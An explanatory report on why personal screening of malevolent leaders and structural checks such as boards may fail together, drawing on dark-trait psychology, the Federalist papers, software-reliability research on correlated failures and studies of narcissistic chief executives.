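# Correlated failure between personal screening and structural checks on malevolent leaders

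## Screening leaders and limiting their power

Some people have a stable tendency to disregard the wellbeing of others, or even to value others' suffering. Such a person can do enormous damage when running a country, an army or a large company, and institutions have two broad ways of protecting themselves. Personal screening means judging candidates' character and keeping the dangerous ones out of the post. Structural checks are rules and bodies, such as boards, courts, audits and elections, that limit every officeholder whatever their character. Many governments and companies rely on some of each. Whether the checks will constrain a dangerous leader whom screening missed depends on why each defence fails.

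### Malevolence and the dark traits

Much of the current interest in screening leaders goes back to Althaus and Baumann (2020), in *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors*, an essay for people who worry about humanity's long-run prospects. They build their account of malevolence on four personality traits that psychologists call the dark tetrad:

- Machiavellianism is a readiness to manipulate and deceive others for one's own ends, with indifference to morality and an obsession with power or wealth.
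- Narcissism is an inflated sense of one's own importance and abilities, with an excessive need for admiration and little empathy.
- Psychopathy combines boldness, callousness and impulsiveness with a lack of guilt and a record of antisocial behaviour.
- Sadism is taking pleasure in inflicting pain.

People who score high on one dark trait tend to score high on the others, so some psychologists propose a single underlying "dark factor", much as others propose a general factor of intelligence. The traits also run on a continuum. Many people flatter their boss or enjoy a rival's embarrassment, but very few would kill former friends to consolidate power. A malevolent leader is one at the far end of this range, with markedly elevated dark traits.

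A judgement of someone's character before an appointment would be of little use five years into the job if character changed often. Althaus and Baumann cite evidence that dark traits are fairly stable over a lifetime and partly heritable, and they know of no established treatment. So an institution that wants fewer malevolent leaders can't count on reforming them.

Malevolent traits are easier to see in some people than in others. The Psychopathy Checklist-Revised, one of the most common psychopathy scales, has twenty items in two groups. One group covers cruelty, grandiosity, manipulativeness and lack of guilt, and the other covers impulsivity, reactive anger and a lack of realistic goals. Althaus and Baumann think that someone who is cruel and manipulative but patient is probably more dangerous than someone who scores high on everything. This report calls the patient kind skilled malevolence,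 where self-control, charm and planning hide the traits, and the other kind clumsy malevolence, where poor self-control reveals them.

### The two defences

Personal screening is any judgement of a person's character used to keep them out of a post. An employer can ask former colleagues and associates to rate a candidate, as companies do with their own managers in "360-degree" assessments. It can also order a background check, using private investigators if necessary. The most thorough version in regular use is probably the American top-secret security clearance, for which investigators interview the applicant's spouses and former spouses, colleagues, friends and neighbours, read medical and psychiatric records, and sometimes give the applicant a polygraph test.

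Structural checks can work by holding leaders accountable. Fearon (2012), in *Electoral Accountability and the Control of Politicians*, calls one person accountable to another if the first is understood to be obliged to act on the second's behalf and the second can reward or punish them for how they do it. In this sense, a chief executive is accountable to a board, and the board to the stockholders. Frequent elections make legislators accountable to voters, whose support they need to stay in office. A court whose judges keep their posts whatever the government thinks of them is also a structural check, but it constrains the government by ruling on the law, not as its employer.

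A board can restrain a chief executive without knowing whether they are a psychopath, as long as it can see what they are doing and stop it. Screening is a forecast about a person, usually made once, before that person has any power over the people making it. A structural check applies to conduct and has many chances to work, but the officeholder also has many chances to weaken it.

### The case for screens that nobody can game

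Althaus and Baumann point out that Hitler, Stalin and Mao, who were directly involved in some of the worst atrocities on record, all seem to have had strongly elevated dark traits. People with such traits may also be overrepresented among business, military and political leaders, since narcissism and Machiavellianism come with a strong desire for power and may help people gain it. They argue that the danger would be greater if a future dictator had advanced technology, including AI, that could make their rule permanent.

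They don't claim that personality explains everything. Political instability and extremist ideology may matter more, and historians may more readily notice dark traits in leaders who did great harm. Their best evidence that personality matters is that Khrushchev and Gorbachev broadly shared Stalin's ideology but did far less damage. This is suggestive, but it covers only a few cases, and the Soviet Union had changed in many other ways by Gorbachev's time.

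Even if personality does matter, current instruments probably could not have screened such people out. Most measures of dark traits are interviews or self-report questionnaires, and a clever candidate will lie. The research behind these instruments is also skewed toward people who got caught, because clinicians tend to diagnose people who have severe personal problems or whose crimes have forced them into therapy.

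This is the most important warning in the essay. The most dangerous individuals, on this account, understand that staying unmasked matters enormously, and they have the self-control, charm and intelligence to manage it. Some put on a character opposite to their own; many dictators passed themselves off as selfless visionaries. Experienced politicians have misjudged them at close range. Truman came away believing that Stalin would stand by his agreements. Churchill remarked that Chamberlain had been wrong to trust Hitler, and that he did not think he himself was wrong about Stalin. (Althaus and Baumann allow that some remarks like these were diplomacy.)

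"Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors" calls for a measure of malevolence that a candidate cannot easily manipulate. Reports from peers are harder to fake than self-reports, but a malevolent person may have charmed those peers for years, or may bribe them. Performance tests that conceal which trait they measure seem to have low validity, though the paper bases this on a cursory reading. Brain scans or other physiological measures might be the hardest to fool, but they would need a lot of scientific progress, and diagnosed psychopaths would be the wrong people to train a detector on. Any test would also wrongly label some harmless people and miss some dangerous ones, and a government might misuse it against its opponents.

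Althaus and Baumann argue that a test for malevolence could be useful even when plenty of people already see through a leader, as they did early on with Hitler, Stalin and Mao. Without objective evidence, a leader's supporters can dismiss an accusation as slander, and the accuser risks reprisals. A test that everybody trusted would turn private suspicion into common knowledge, which would let people act on it together.

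This answer requires a valid test that resists gaming, a strong norm of applying it to political leaders, and wide public trust in the result. A malevolent candidate only has to undermine one of these, and attacking public trust in the testers looks a good deal easier than fooling a brain scanner. Althaus and Baumann are more hopeful about partial adoption by a few companies or government departments, which seems more realistic. In *Risks from malevolent actors*, the careers organization 80,000 Hours suggests that institutions could make non-malevolence a condition of political office or of influence over powerful new technologies. It also notes that it knows of very little work on the topic.

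Difficulty is only one reason for the neglect. Althaus and Baumann suggest that most people overrate their ability to judge character, so they see no need for a test. A company or party may also benefit from a ruthless leader, at least for a while, in which case the people running the screen don't much want it to work.

Althaus and Baumann concede it is plausible that many of the promising political remedies, such as checks and balances, the separation of powers and democracy itself, are already in place. They present these as ways to prevent malevolent people from rising to power, although checks and balances mainly constrain people who already hold it. They still focus on personality because tens of millions of people already work on stable politics and the rule of law, while hardly anyone works on measuring malevolence.

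That argument about where to put additional effort is reasonable, but it leaves out whom the extra screening would stop. Better screening adds little if it mostly turns away people whom the courts and the legislature would have contained anyway, and a great deal if it turns away people who would have got round them. Likewise, the value of stronger institutions depends on whether they would stop people whom screening misses. Most of the remedies proposed in *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, a post on fanatical and malevolent actors, are structural, such as safeguarding liberal democracies and preventing coups that rely on AI. clare diane, a commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum, recounts a stronger position, that good governance and reducing the influence of dangerous actors are mutually exclusive strategies and that governance is much more tractable and important. The two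 strategies do not seem mutually exclusive, since a company can vet its chief executive and also keep an independent board, but time and attention are limited, and people who trust one defence may well neglect the other.

### An old pairing

The idea of both screening leaders and limiting their power predates personality psychology. *The Federalist 57*, published on 19 February 1788, argued that every constitution should aim first to obtain rulers with the wisdom to discern the common good and the virtue to pursue it, and then to take "the most effectual precautions for keeping them virtuous" while they hold office. It was one of a series of newspaper essays that Alexander Hamilton, James Madison and John Jay published in 1787 and 1788, under the shared pen name Publius, to persuade New Yorkers to ratify the United States Constitution. Hamilton and Madison both claimed to have written it,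 but scholars generally attribute it to Madison.

Madison relies on the election itself to screen representatives. Because voters have singled the representative out, "we are to presume" that he has, in general, the qualities that earned their preference. Madison offers this only as a presumption, which he defends partly by arguing that ambitious men will find it harder to sway five or six thousand electors by intrigue, and rich men to bribe them, than five or six hundred.

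He relies partly on the representative's gratitude to the voters, which offers no protection if the representative is malevolent. He also relies on pride and vanity, which tie a representative to the system that honours him. But he says these securities would be "very insufficient" without frequent elections, which remind representatives that their power will end and that voters will review how they used it. He adds that lawmakers have to live under their own laws, which he describes as one of the strongest bonds between rulers and people. Even so, he admits that all these precautions together may fail to control "the caprice and wickedness of man", and asks whether human prudence can devise anything more.

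*The Federalist 51*, published thirteen days earlier, relies much less on virtue. Publius proposes to make up for "the defect of better motives" with "opposite and rival interests". The people who run each branch of government get the legal means and a personal motive to resist the other branches: "Ambition must be made to counteract ambition." This is a defence for when selection has already failed. Law & Liberty's *The Rational Federalist* compares the idea to Adam Smith's invisible hand, with institutions channelling self-interest towards the public good as markets do.

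Publius expected many ambitious men in office and reckoned that their rivals' ambition would restrain them, but this works only if the rivals are really separate. The members of each branch should therefore have "as little agency as possible" in appointing the members of the others. Ideally the people would choose all of them through unconnected channels, and neither the executive nor the judges would depend on the legislature for their pay. Publius makes an exception for the appointment of judges, because the job needs special qualifications and because permanent tenure soon destroys any sense of dependence on whoever appointed them. Federalism adds a "double security", in which state and national governments control each other while each also controls itself. The worry in 1788 was already that a check fails when the person under it helps choose the checkers.

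Political scientists still distinguish between screening leaders and limiting their power, usually under the names selection and sanctions, and they often treat the two as competing uses of the same effort. Mansbridge (2008), in *A 'Selection Model' of Political Representation*, argues that voters who find a representative with the right goals and a verifiable reputation for competence and honesty can elect that person and then do relatively little monitoring. The more likely the two sides are to share goals, the more worthwhile it is to put effort into the initial choice. This is sensible for ordinary politicians, especially where the job is hard to monitor and calls for flexibility. It is harder to apply to skilled malevolent people, who set out to build the reputation for honesty that voters rely on.

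### Four routes to failing together

How much protection, then, do the two defences give as a pair? If they fail for unrelated reasons, their failure rates multiply, and a malevolent person will seldom get past both. If they fail for the same reasons, the combined protection is weaker than it looks. There are four routes by which they could fail together:

- A shared trait. The charm and self-control that carry a candidate through interviews and reference checks might also win over the directors who are meant to supervise the successful candidate.
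- A shared institution. Where the same board picks the chief executive and then oversees the chief executive, whatever misled its members at the interview may go on misleading them afterwards.
- One defence weakening the other. An organization may spend less on oversight because it trusts its screening, either as a deliberate economy of the kind Mansbridge recommends or out of plain complacency.
- Control from the top job. A malevolent person who is already in charge can fill the oversight bodies with allies, and can also decide who does the screening from then on.

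## What it means for two defences to fail independently

Joint failure means that a malevolent candidate passes the screen and then defeats the structural checks. The miss rate is the share of malevolent candidates that the screen lets through, and the capture rate is the share of malevolent officeholders who defeat the checks on them. If the miss rate is 16% and the capture rate is 15%, multiplying them implies that about 2.4% of malevolent candidates will get past both defences. That is correct only if the two failures are statistically independent, meaning that learning that a candidate fooled the interviewers doesn't change your estimate of their chances against the board.

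People often use "independent" for something weaker than independent failure. Littlewood and Strigini (2004), in *Redundancy and Diversity in Security*, complain that software engineers used to write about "independent" teams building "independent" programs in the hope that the programs would fail independently, although only independence of failure has a formal definition. An organization can make the same mistake about its recruiters and directors. The two groups may never have met and may use quite different methods, but both deal with the same person, so their failures may still be correlated.

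### The formula

The general rule covers dependent failures as well as independent ones:

> joint failure = miss rate × capture rate + covariance

Littlewood and Strigini apply this rule, which comes from research on software reliability, to two intrusion detectors, programs that watch a computer network for break-ins. Each possible attack has some chance of getting past each detector. The probability that both miss the next attack is the average of the product of these two chances over all possible attacks, weighted by how likely each attack is. For leaders, the attacks correspond to malevolent candidates, and the two detectors to the screen and the structural checks.

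Covariance measures whether the same people tend to beat both defences. Each malevolent candidate's chance of passing the screen differs from the average by some amount, as does their chance of capturing the checks. Covariance is the average, over all the candidates, of the product of these two differences. It is positive if people who are unusually good at getting through interviews also tend to be unusually good at getting round a board, and negative if they tend to be unusually bad at it. It is zero if one defence works equally well against everyone, because then it doesn't matter whom the other one lets through.

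All of these averages cover only malevolent candidates. Wrongly rejecting harmless people is a real drawback of screening, but it has no effect on joint failure. The capture rate in the formula must be the rate that would result if every malevolent candidate took office, including those the screen rejects. No organization can observe this rate directly, since it never finds out what the people it rejected would have done.

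The rule in this form also assumes that, for any particular candidate, luck in passing the screen does not affect what happens later. For example, a referee being on holiday during the background check does not make the auditors less effective. The assumption is less safe if the same people do both the screening and the supervising.

### An invented example

Nobody has measured these rates for malevolent leaders, so the numbers are invented. Suppose 1,000 malevolent people apply for powerful posts, and everyone who passes the screen gets one. Of the applicants, 90% are clumsy and 10% are skilled at hiding their malevolence. The screen misses 10% of the clumsy and 70% of the skilled, or 16% overall. If all 1,000 took office, 10% of the clumsy and 60% of the skilled would capture the checks, or 15% overall.

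| | Clumsy | Skilled | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malevolent candidates | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Pass the screen | 90 | 70 | 160 |
| Pass the screen and capture the checks | 9 | 42 | 51 |
| Capture the checks if there is no screen | 90 | 60 | 150 |

Multiplying the overall rates gives a joint failure rate of 2.4%. The true rate is 5.1%, and the difference of 2.7 percentage points is the covariance. Nearly all of the covariance comes from the skilled group, who are 54 points more likely than the average candidate to pass the screen and 45 points more likely to capture the checks. This group makes up a tenth of the candidates but accounts for more than four fifths of the joint failures.

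An organization that multiplied the failure rates of its two defences would expect 24 captures but get 51, about twice as many. It would get 150 if it relied on the checks alone, so adding the screen prevents about two thirds of the captures even though the two failures are strongly correlated. Discovering that two defences tend to fail together is therefore a poor reason to abandon either of them, although it is a reason to lower your estimate of the protection they give.

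The example also shows that the average miss rate is a bad guide to whether a screen is worth improving. If a new questionnaire caught every clumsy candidate, the miss rate would drop from 16% to 7%, but joint failure would only fall from 5.1% to 4.2%. A screen that instead halved the miss rate for skilled candidates, and did no better with clumsy ones, would have a higher overall miss rate, 12.5%, but lower joint failure, 3.0%. Littlewood and Strigini make the same point about intrusion detectors, and want testers to report results for each type of attack as well as an average.

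### The selection effect

Of the 160 malevolent people who get through the screen, 70 (44%) are skilled, compared with 10% of the original candidates. And 51 of the 160 (32%) capture their checks, compared with 15% without a screen.

Those two percentages differ because of a selection effect. The screen has removed most of the people whom the board would have handled easily, so those who remain are harder for it to handle on average. Screening has not damaged the checks, because a clumsy officeholder still has a 10% chance of capturing the board and a skilled one still has a 60% chance. The number of captured boards also falls greatly.

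Now suppose the screen does weaken the checks, because the organization holds fewer audits once it has one, perhaps out of complacency. Capture rates rise to 20% for clumsy officeholders and 70% for skilled ones. Joint failure then rises from 5.1% to 6.7%, and the share of malevolent officeholders who capture their checks rises from 32% to 42%. The increase from 15% to 32% still comes from selection, and only the further increase to 42% comes from worse checks.

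In practice an outsider would see only that malevolent leaders capture their boards 15% of the time in organizations that don't screen and 42% of the time in organizations that do. To separate the two causes, they would have to compare leaders of the same type, which is difficult because the skilled type is by definition hard to identify. It would be easier to examine the checks directly, for example by counting audits or reading board minutes from before and after the organization began screening.

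Because of the selection effect, an organization needs the capture rate for malevolent leaders who passed a similar screen. Multiplying that rate (32% here) by the screen's 16% miss rate gives the correct chance that both defences fail against a malevolent candidate, 5.1%. Applying a capture rate from organizations with no screen to people who have passed one gives the wrong answer.

### A test of independence with 27 programs

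Software engineers had the same problem in the 1980s, and they could study it by experiment, which people who study dictators cannot do. They tested multi-version, or N-version, programming, in which several teams write the same program separately, the computer runs all the versions at once, and a majority vote decides the output. They hoped that separate teams would make different mistakes. According to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026), the idea dates from 1978, and people have recently begun to experiment with it again because language models have made extra versions cheap to produce.

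John Knight and Nancy Leveson suspected that people working separately on a hard problem often make the same mistakes. To test this, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), they had 27 students, nine at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine, each write a program from the same specification. The program had to read simulated radar data and decide whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Knight and Leveson told the students not to discuss the work with one another, and accepted each program only after it passed 200 randomly generated tests. They then ran every program on a million more tests and compared the results with those of a separate reference program, which had already been through several million tests.

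Individually, the programs were very good. Six never failed, and 23 of the 27 succeeded on more than 99.9% of the tests. But on 1,255 tests two or more programs failed together, and on two of those tests eight did. If the programs had failed independently at their individual rates, two or more would have failed together on only about 126 tests. The test statistic for this difference was 100.51, and any value above 2.33 would reject independence at the 99% level.

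Four programmers wrongly assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was as good as comparing the angles, which is true in pure mathematics but false on a computer that rounds its numbers. Several others forgot one of the two ways three points can lie on a straight line. About half of all the faults involved more than one program, and these shared faults occurred across both universities. The most experienced real-time programmer, who had worked at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, wrote a program that shared several faults with other programs.

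The experiment used one small problem, and most of the programmers were students with little professional experience. Knight and Leveson say the result may not extend to other programs. Some proponents of the technique attacked the experiment, and Knight and Leveson accused them of making inaccurate statements about it in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. Still, Littlewood and Strigini report that experiments have found quite strongly correlated failures between real software versions.

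People who cite the experiment against multi-version programming tend to leave out a more encouraging result. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in their review *Modelling software design diversity*, point out that Knight and Leveson also calculated how every possible trio of their programs would have done under majority voting. On average the trios were about ten times more reliable than the single programs. However, some trios were considerably worse than some of the single programs, so the average gain is a poor guide to how any particular trio will perform. The average result follows the same pattern as the invented example, where the combined defence falls well short of what multiplication suggests but is still much better than one defence alone.

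### Why varying difficulty makes failures correlated

The programs failed together even though the programmers had not copied from each other. Eckhardt and Lee (1985) proved in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, a NASA report, that we should expect this.

Imagine all the programs that competent people might write for some job. On any given input, a certain fraction of them would fail, which later writers call the difficulty of the input. If you draw two programs at random, without letting the choice of one influence the choice of the other, the chance that both fail on that input is the difficulty squared. The chance that both fail on an unknown input is therefore the average of the squared difficulties. This equals the square of the average difficulty, which is what you would get by assuming independence, plus the variance, which measures how much difficulty differs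 from input to input. The variance is positive unless every input is equally hard, so two programs written in complete isolation will otherwise, on average, fail together more often than if their failures were independent.

Eckhardt and Lee illustrate this with two similar coins. Under one condition each coin has a 40% chance of landing tails, and under another each has a 60% chance. Someone picks the condition at random and tosses both coins. Each coin lands tails half the time, so if they were independent, both would land tails 25% of the time. The true figure is 26%, because the two coins always share a condition. The difference is small here, but it can be very large when most cases are easy and a few are hard. In one of their hypothetical cases, a system of five programs fails roughly a hundred times less often than a single program, whereas the independence assumption implies that it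 would fail more than a hundred thousand times less often.

Littlewood, Popov and colleagues explain the intuition with aircraft flight control software in *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques* (2000). Landing in turbulent wind shear is harder to program for than level flight in calm air. If one of two programs fails, it was probably dealing with something difficult, so the other is more likely to fail too. The programs can therefore fail independently on each input and still have correlated failures when you don't know the input. In the same way, a candidate who has fooled the screen is probably a difficult case. In the invented example, fooling the screen raises the chance that the candidate is skilled from 10% to 44%.

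Their paper is about two methods of finding faults in a single program. This is closer to screening plus checks than two programs voting would be, because both methods look for the same fault, just as the screen and the checks face the same person. Using one method twice always does worse than independence implies, unless every fault is equally hard to find. Among the invented candidates, a second interview of the same kind as the first would leave 5.8% of malevolent people undetected, whereas multiplying the two interviews' miss rates would give 2.6%. Most organizations that add another round of interviews probably gain less than they think.

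Screening and checks are different methods, though, and what is hard for one may be easy for the other. *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* (Littlewood and Miller, 1989) extends the proof to programs that teams have written by deliberately different methods. Each method has its own pattern of difficulty, so the variance is replaced by the covariance between the two patterns, which can be negative. If the inputs that defeat one method are mostly easy for the other, the two programs fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent.

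This is possible for leaders too, at least on paper. Keep the average miss rate at 16% and the average capture rate at 15%, but suppose that clumsy officeholders had a 16% chance of capturing the checks and skilled ones only 6%. Joint failure would then be 1.9%, lower than the 2.4% that comes from multiplying the averages, which is why it is attractive to design checks that are strong where the screen is weak. But there is no particular reason to expect this to happen by accident, since patience and charm seem useful against boards as well as interviewers. The 2001 review calls the practical value of negative correlation "moot" in software, and finds no way at present to justify assuming it in a real system. Calculations from Knight and Leveson's programs gave a positive correlation. A different experiment, in which researchers had planted errors on purpose, did produce a negative one, but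 the review describes that case as rather contrived.

Bishop and Strigini (2014), in *Estimating worst case failure dependency with partial knowledge of the difficulty function*, show that for a given average and range of difficulty, joint failure is highest when every case is either as easy as possible or as hard as possible. The invented example has that shape, with 90% of candidates at one extreme and 10% at the other. If some candidates were moderately skilled, and the averages and extremes stayed the same, joint failure would be below 5.1%.

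Bishop and Strigini also derive a cruder limit. Applied to leaders, it means that the rate of joint failure can't exceed the miss rate multiplied by the capture rate of the most capable type of candidate. Here that is 16% of 60%, or 9.6%. This limit doesn't require an estimate of how many candidates are skilled, but it does require some idea of how the checks would fare against the worst person they might face. Bishop and Strigini admit that even for software there is currently no credible way to estimate such numbers for a specific safety system.

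Observing joint failures won't solve the problem. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that experiments cannot establish independence when failures are extremely rare, and that subjective arguments are too weak to justify assuming it. Malevolent people reaching high office and then defeating every check is, we hope, also rare, and historians will never have enough trials to test whether the two defences fail independently.

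### Candidates who are trying to get through

One objection to using probabilities here is that a malevolent candidate passes an interview on purpose, whereas a flight control program meets bad weather by chance. Computer security researchers have raised the same objection about hackers, and Littlewood and Strigini reply to it at some length.

Littlewood and Strigini compare the claim that probability doesn't apply to deliberate attacks with an older argument about software. Programmers used to say that software failures were systematic, because a program that fails on a certain input will fail on it every time, and that it therefore made no sense to talk about their probability. But nobody knows in advance which inputs will turn up, so users can't predict when the program will fail. Similarly, an attacker acts deliberately but doesn't know everything about the system, and its owner doesn't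 know who will attack next, or when, or how. The owner is therefore still uncertain whether the system will fail. For one-off events, where nobody can count frequencies, Littlewood and Strigini treat a probability as a strength of belief.

This seems right for a company choosing a chief executive. The candidate knows what they intend, but the company does not and has to act on an estimate of the odds. The estimate can be useful without being accurate. Littlewood and Strigini say that probabilistic methods are strongest in comparisons that hold for a wide range of values, such as that one design will be more reliable than another. The figure of 5.1% is worthless as a forecast, but the two defences together are weaker than multiplying their failure probabilities suggests whenever the covariance is positive.

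They also dispute the more pessimistic view that a second defence is useless against a deliberate attacker because whoever can beat one can beat two. Their example is the thirteen root servers that the internet's address system relied on. If an attacker has to guess a separate password for each server, having thirteen multiplies the work by thirteen. If he finds a flaw that opens a back door in all of them, the extra servers hardly slow him down. So even when a malevolent leader is deliberately trying to get past both interview panels and boards, it is a factual question whether charm gets him past both almost as easily as one.

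But Littlewood and Strigini concede that deliberate attackers differ from bad weather in some ways. Once someone discovers a hole, others may exploit it intensively until the owner fixes it, and attackers control the mix of attacks. The 10% share of skilled candidates in the invented example could likewise change. If advice on how to answer the questionnaire spread, some clumsy people might learn to pass as skilled, and others might stop applying. Suppose the skilled share rose to 30%. The miss rate would rise to 28%, the capture rate to 25%, and joint failure to 13.3%, though neither defence had become worse against a given type of person.

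In the extreme case where every malevolent candidate is skilled, the screen would miss 70% of them, 60% would capture the checks, and 42% would get past both. The covariance would be zero because all the candidates would be equally hard to stop, so the two defences would fail independently in the statistical sense. They would still give little protection, because independence only helps when each defence is reasonably good at stopping the people it faces.

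## Do the traits that pass a screen also help a leader capture a board?

In the invented example, the two defences failed together because skilled candidates were assumed to do better than clumsy ones with both interviewers and boards. The argument that this also happens with real people is that some dark traits help people do well when others evaluate them, and the same traits help them win over or intimidate the people who are supposed to oversee them. If both claims are true, the people most likely to get past a screen are also the most likely to capture the checks, so the two failures are correlated.

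Even if malevolent people generally interview well, failures of the two checks need not be correlated, because covariance depends on the differences among those people. A trait could easily help at one stage and hurt at the other, as recklessness might impress an interviewer and appal an auditor a year later. Interviewers also spend only an hour or so with a candidate, while directors may deal with the same person for ten years.

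Researchers have tested these claims mostly in companies and mostly for narcissism and psychopathy. None of the researchers below followed the same people from the interview to the boardroom.

### Impressing evaluators

The clearest evidence concerns narcissism. Paulhus, Westlake and colleagues (2013), in *Self-presentation style in job interviews*, videotaped 72 people acting as job applicants and led some to expect an expert interviewer and others a non-expert. When they expected an expert, people low in narcissism promoted themselves less, presumably because an expert might catch them out, while narcissists promoted themselves more. The researchers then had 222 raters evaluate videos of applicants who were high or low in narcissism and of European or East Asian heritage. Narcissists of European heritage got the best ratings, and the narcissists' advantage came mainly from frequent self-praise.

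Hiring better interviewers may not fix interviews, since expecting an expert widened the gap in self-promotion. It is unclear whether real experts would be taken in as the raters were. In UBC Psychology's *Job interviews reward narcissists, punish applicants from modest cultures*, Paulhus sensibly advises interviewers to look past superficial charm and consider a candidate's long-term fit, but he doesn't explain how.

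Grijalva, Harms and colleagues (2014), in *Narcissism and Leadership*, combined the results of earlier studies and found that narcissists are more likely than others to become leaders, but are neither better nor worse at leading. They seem to get chosen because they are extraverted. Many harmless people are extraverted too, so a screen that marked down extraverts would mostly turn away harmless candidates.

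Psychopathy is harder to study, because companies rarely let psychologists assess their managers. *Corporate Psychopathy* (Babiak, Neumann and Hare, 2010) drew on Babiak's work as a consultant to seven American companies or American branches of global ones. He scored 203 of their managers and professionals on the Psychopathy Checklist-Revised, using interviews, company records and conversations with their bosses, peers and subordinates. The companies had picked all 203 for management development programmes.

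The checklist runs from 0 to 40. Four fifths of the group scored 3 or less. Eight people scored 30 or more, the usual research threshold for psychopathy, which about 15% of male offenders reach. The researchers compared the scores with ratings that the companies had collected for their own purposes. Colleagues had rated most of the managers in 360-degree assessments, and the managers' bosses had usually written the performance appraisals. The table shows some of the correlations, with the checklist's items divided into four groups.

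| Company's rating | Charm, lying and manipulation | Lack of remorse and empathy | Impulsive, irresponsible lifestyle | Antisocial behaviour | Total score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Communication skills | 0.34 | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.33 |
| Strategic thinking | 0.31 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Leadership skills | 0.06 | −0.06 | −0.15 | −0.22 | 0.04 |
| Management style | −0.48 | −0.48 | −0.46 | −0.36 | −0.49 |
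| Team player | −0.71 | −0.66 | −0.58 | −0.52 | −0.71 |
| Performance appraisal | −0.40 | −0.40 | −0.40 | −0.42 | −0.41 |

Managers with more psychopathic traits came across as better communicators and strategic thinkers but much worse colleagues, and their bosses gave them poor appraisals. Yet total psychopathy score was unrelated to rank (a correlation of 0.02) or to whether the company had identified someone as having high potential. Of the nine people who scored 25 or more, two were vice-presidents and two were directors.

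Babiak and colleagues conclude that presentation skills can make up for bad performance when senior people decide whom to promote. They also say that once decision makers believe somebody is a future leader, bad reviews don't seem to change their minds. If so, the screen had already collected the necessary evidence, but the people who could act on it relied on their own impression instead.

The figure for team players may partly reflect one set of opinions counted twice, because the one person who scored the checklist had talked to the same sorts of colleagues who filled in the assessments. The sample also excludes anyone the companies had already passed over or sacked. Psychopathic traits might well hurt most people's careers, and the study would contain only the exceptions.

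Larger reviews find weaker effects. Landay, Harms and Credé (2019), in *Shall We Serve the Dark Lords?*, pooled 92 independent samples and found that psychopathic tendencies had a weak positive correlation with becoming a leader and a weak negative one with being an effective leader. They suggest that concern about psychopathic leaders may be overblown, and Credé told Iowa State University (2018) that there is no evidence that psychopaths staff every executive suite.

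That is a fair reply to the worry as newspapers present it, but it does little to show that screening works. If the usual ways of choosing leaders screened out psychopathy, the correlation between psychopathy and becoming a leader would be clearly negative. Landay and Harms similarly say in a summary for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology (SPSP) that selection is failing to screen out men with psychopathic tendencies at all. Among women, the tendencies made little difference to becoming a leader. The correlation is an imperfect measure of screening, though, because people with these traits may go after more leadership jobs.

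Most of the evidence suggests that Machiavellianism doesn't help people fool an institution, though it ought to be the most useful dark trait for doing so. *A Meta-Analysis of the Dark Triad and Work Behavior* (O'Boyle, Forsyth and colleagues, 2012) combined 245 samples totaling nearly 44,000 people and found that Machiavellianism and psychopathy were both associated with poorer job performance. So the average manipulator apparently doesn't look good at work. The best manipulators may be missing from these data, since people can fake their answers on personality tests. None of these researchers measured sadism, and it's hard to see how it would charm anybody.

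### Choosing and steering the directors

A chief executive can make a board easier to deal with by influencing who sits on it. Zhu and Chen (2015), in *Narcissism, director selection, and risk-taking spending*, found that more powerful chief executives tended to get new directors whose level of narcissism was closer to their own. They were also more likely to get new directors who had already worked with another similarly narcissistic chief executive.

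Chen's article for general readers in INSEAD Knowledge, *When CEO Narcissism Spreads to the Board*, reports that new directors' personalities tended to match the chief executive's more closely when the chief executive had more power, for example by also chairing the board or being the majority shareholder. This link was stronger when a new director differed more from the chief executive demographically. Chen thinks that chief executives were satisfying the demand for a diverse board while picking people who thought like them. The more closely new directors matched a narcissistic chief executive, the more the company went on to spend on acquisitions, capital investment, and research and development.

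This is the most direct evidence that a dark trait and a weakened check go together. But the mechanism is that people like those who resemble them, and powerful people get more of what they like. By the same reasoning, a powerful and modest chief executive would end up with modest directors, who might be just as reluctant to object. Narcissism mainly affects how the chief executive uses a friendly board.

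Tuggle, Borgholthaus and colleagues (2024), in *Setting the tone to get their way*, analysed transcripts of board meetings at 88 public companies, covering 197 chief executives over about twenty years. They used text analysis software to judge whether discussion of risk was positive or negative in tone. The tone was more positive under narcissistic chief executives, especially those who also chaired the board. Boards that discussed risk more positively later spent more on risky ventures.

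A chief executive who chairs the board can set the agenda, decide who speaks and bring in sympathetic outside experts. The Strategic Management Society also mentions the choice of venue, since directors may be more receptive to a proposal they hear somewhere tropical in winter.

Transcripts are much better evidence than guesses about boardroom discussions, but companies had to agree to provide them. According to the press release *Study shows how narcissistic CEOs influence boards of directors*, the researchers approached firms to ask for them. Dolan (2024), in *How narcissistic CEOs steer boardroom conversations toward risk-taking*, puts the pool from which the 88 came at more than 1,900. A board with something to hide would presumably refuse, so the worst cases are probably missing, which may make the effect look smaller than it is. A cheerful discussion is also far from capture. Directors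 who back a bold acquisition may be right about it, and they can still sack the chief executive if it goes wrong.

None of this work covers intimidation, for which the evidence is anecdotal. While Babiak was collecting data, the companies disciplined two managers with high psychopathy scores, one over conflict with his boss and the other for poor technical work. Both kept their jobs, at least at the time, and started legal action against their employers. The companies dismissed two other people for poor performance, and neither had a high score. You can't conclude much from four people, but a manager who expects a lawsuit has a reason to leave a difficult subordinate alone.

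### Colleagues, auditors and courts

Directors may see a chief executive only a few times a year, usually at a meeting with a prepared agenda. Other senior managers see far more of the chief executive, and some of them, such as the finance director, help run the internal controls the board relies on. Junge, Graf-Vlachy and colleagues (2024), in *Narcissism at the CEO–TMT Interface*, studied top management teams at about 1,600 large and mid-sized American companies from 2015 to 2019. They estimated each executive's narcissism from LinkedIn, using the number of pictures of the executive, the length of the "About" section, and the numbers of jobs, skills and credentials listed.

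Across 4,396 appointments, chief executives who were one standard deviation higher in narcissism had new managers who were, on average, 0.18 standard deviations higher, which is a small effect. Adding the chief executive's narcissism to the model raised the explained variance in new managers' narcissism from 6.2% to 7.5%.

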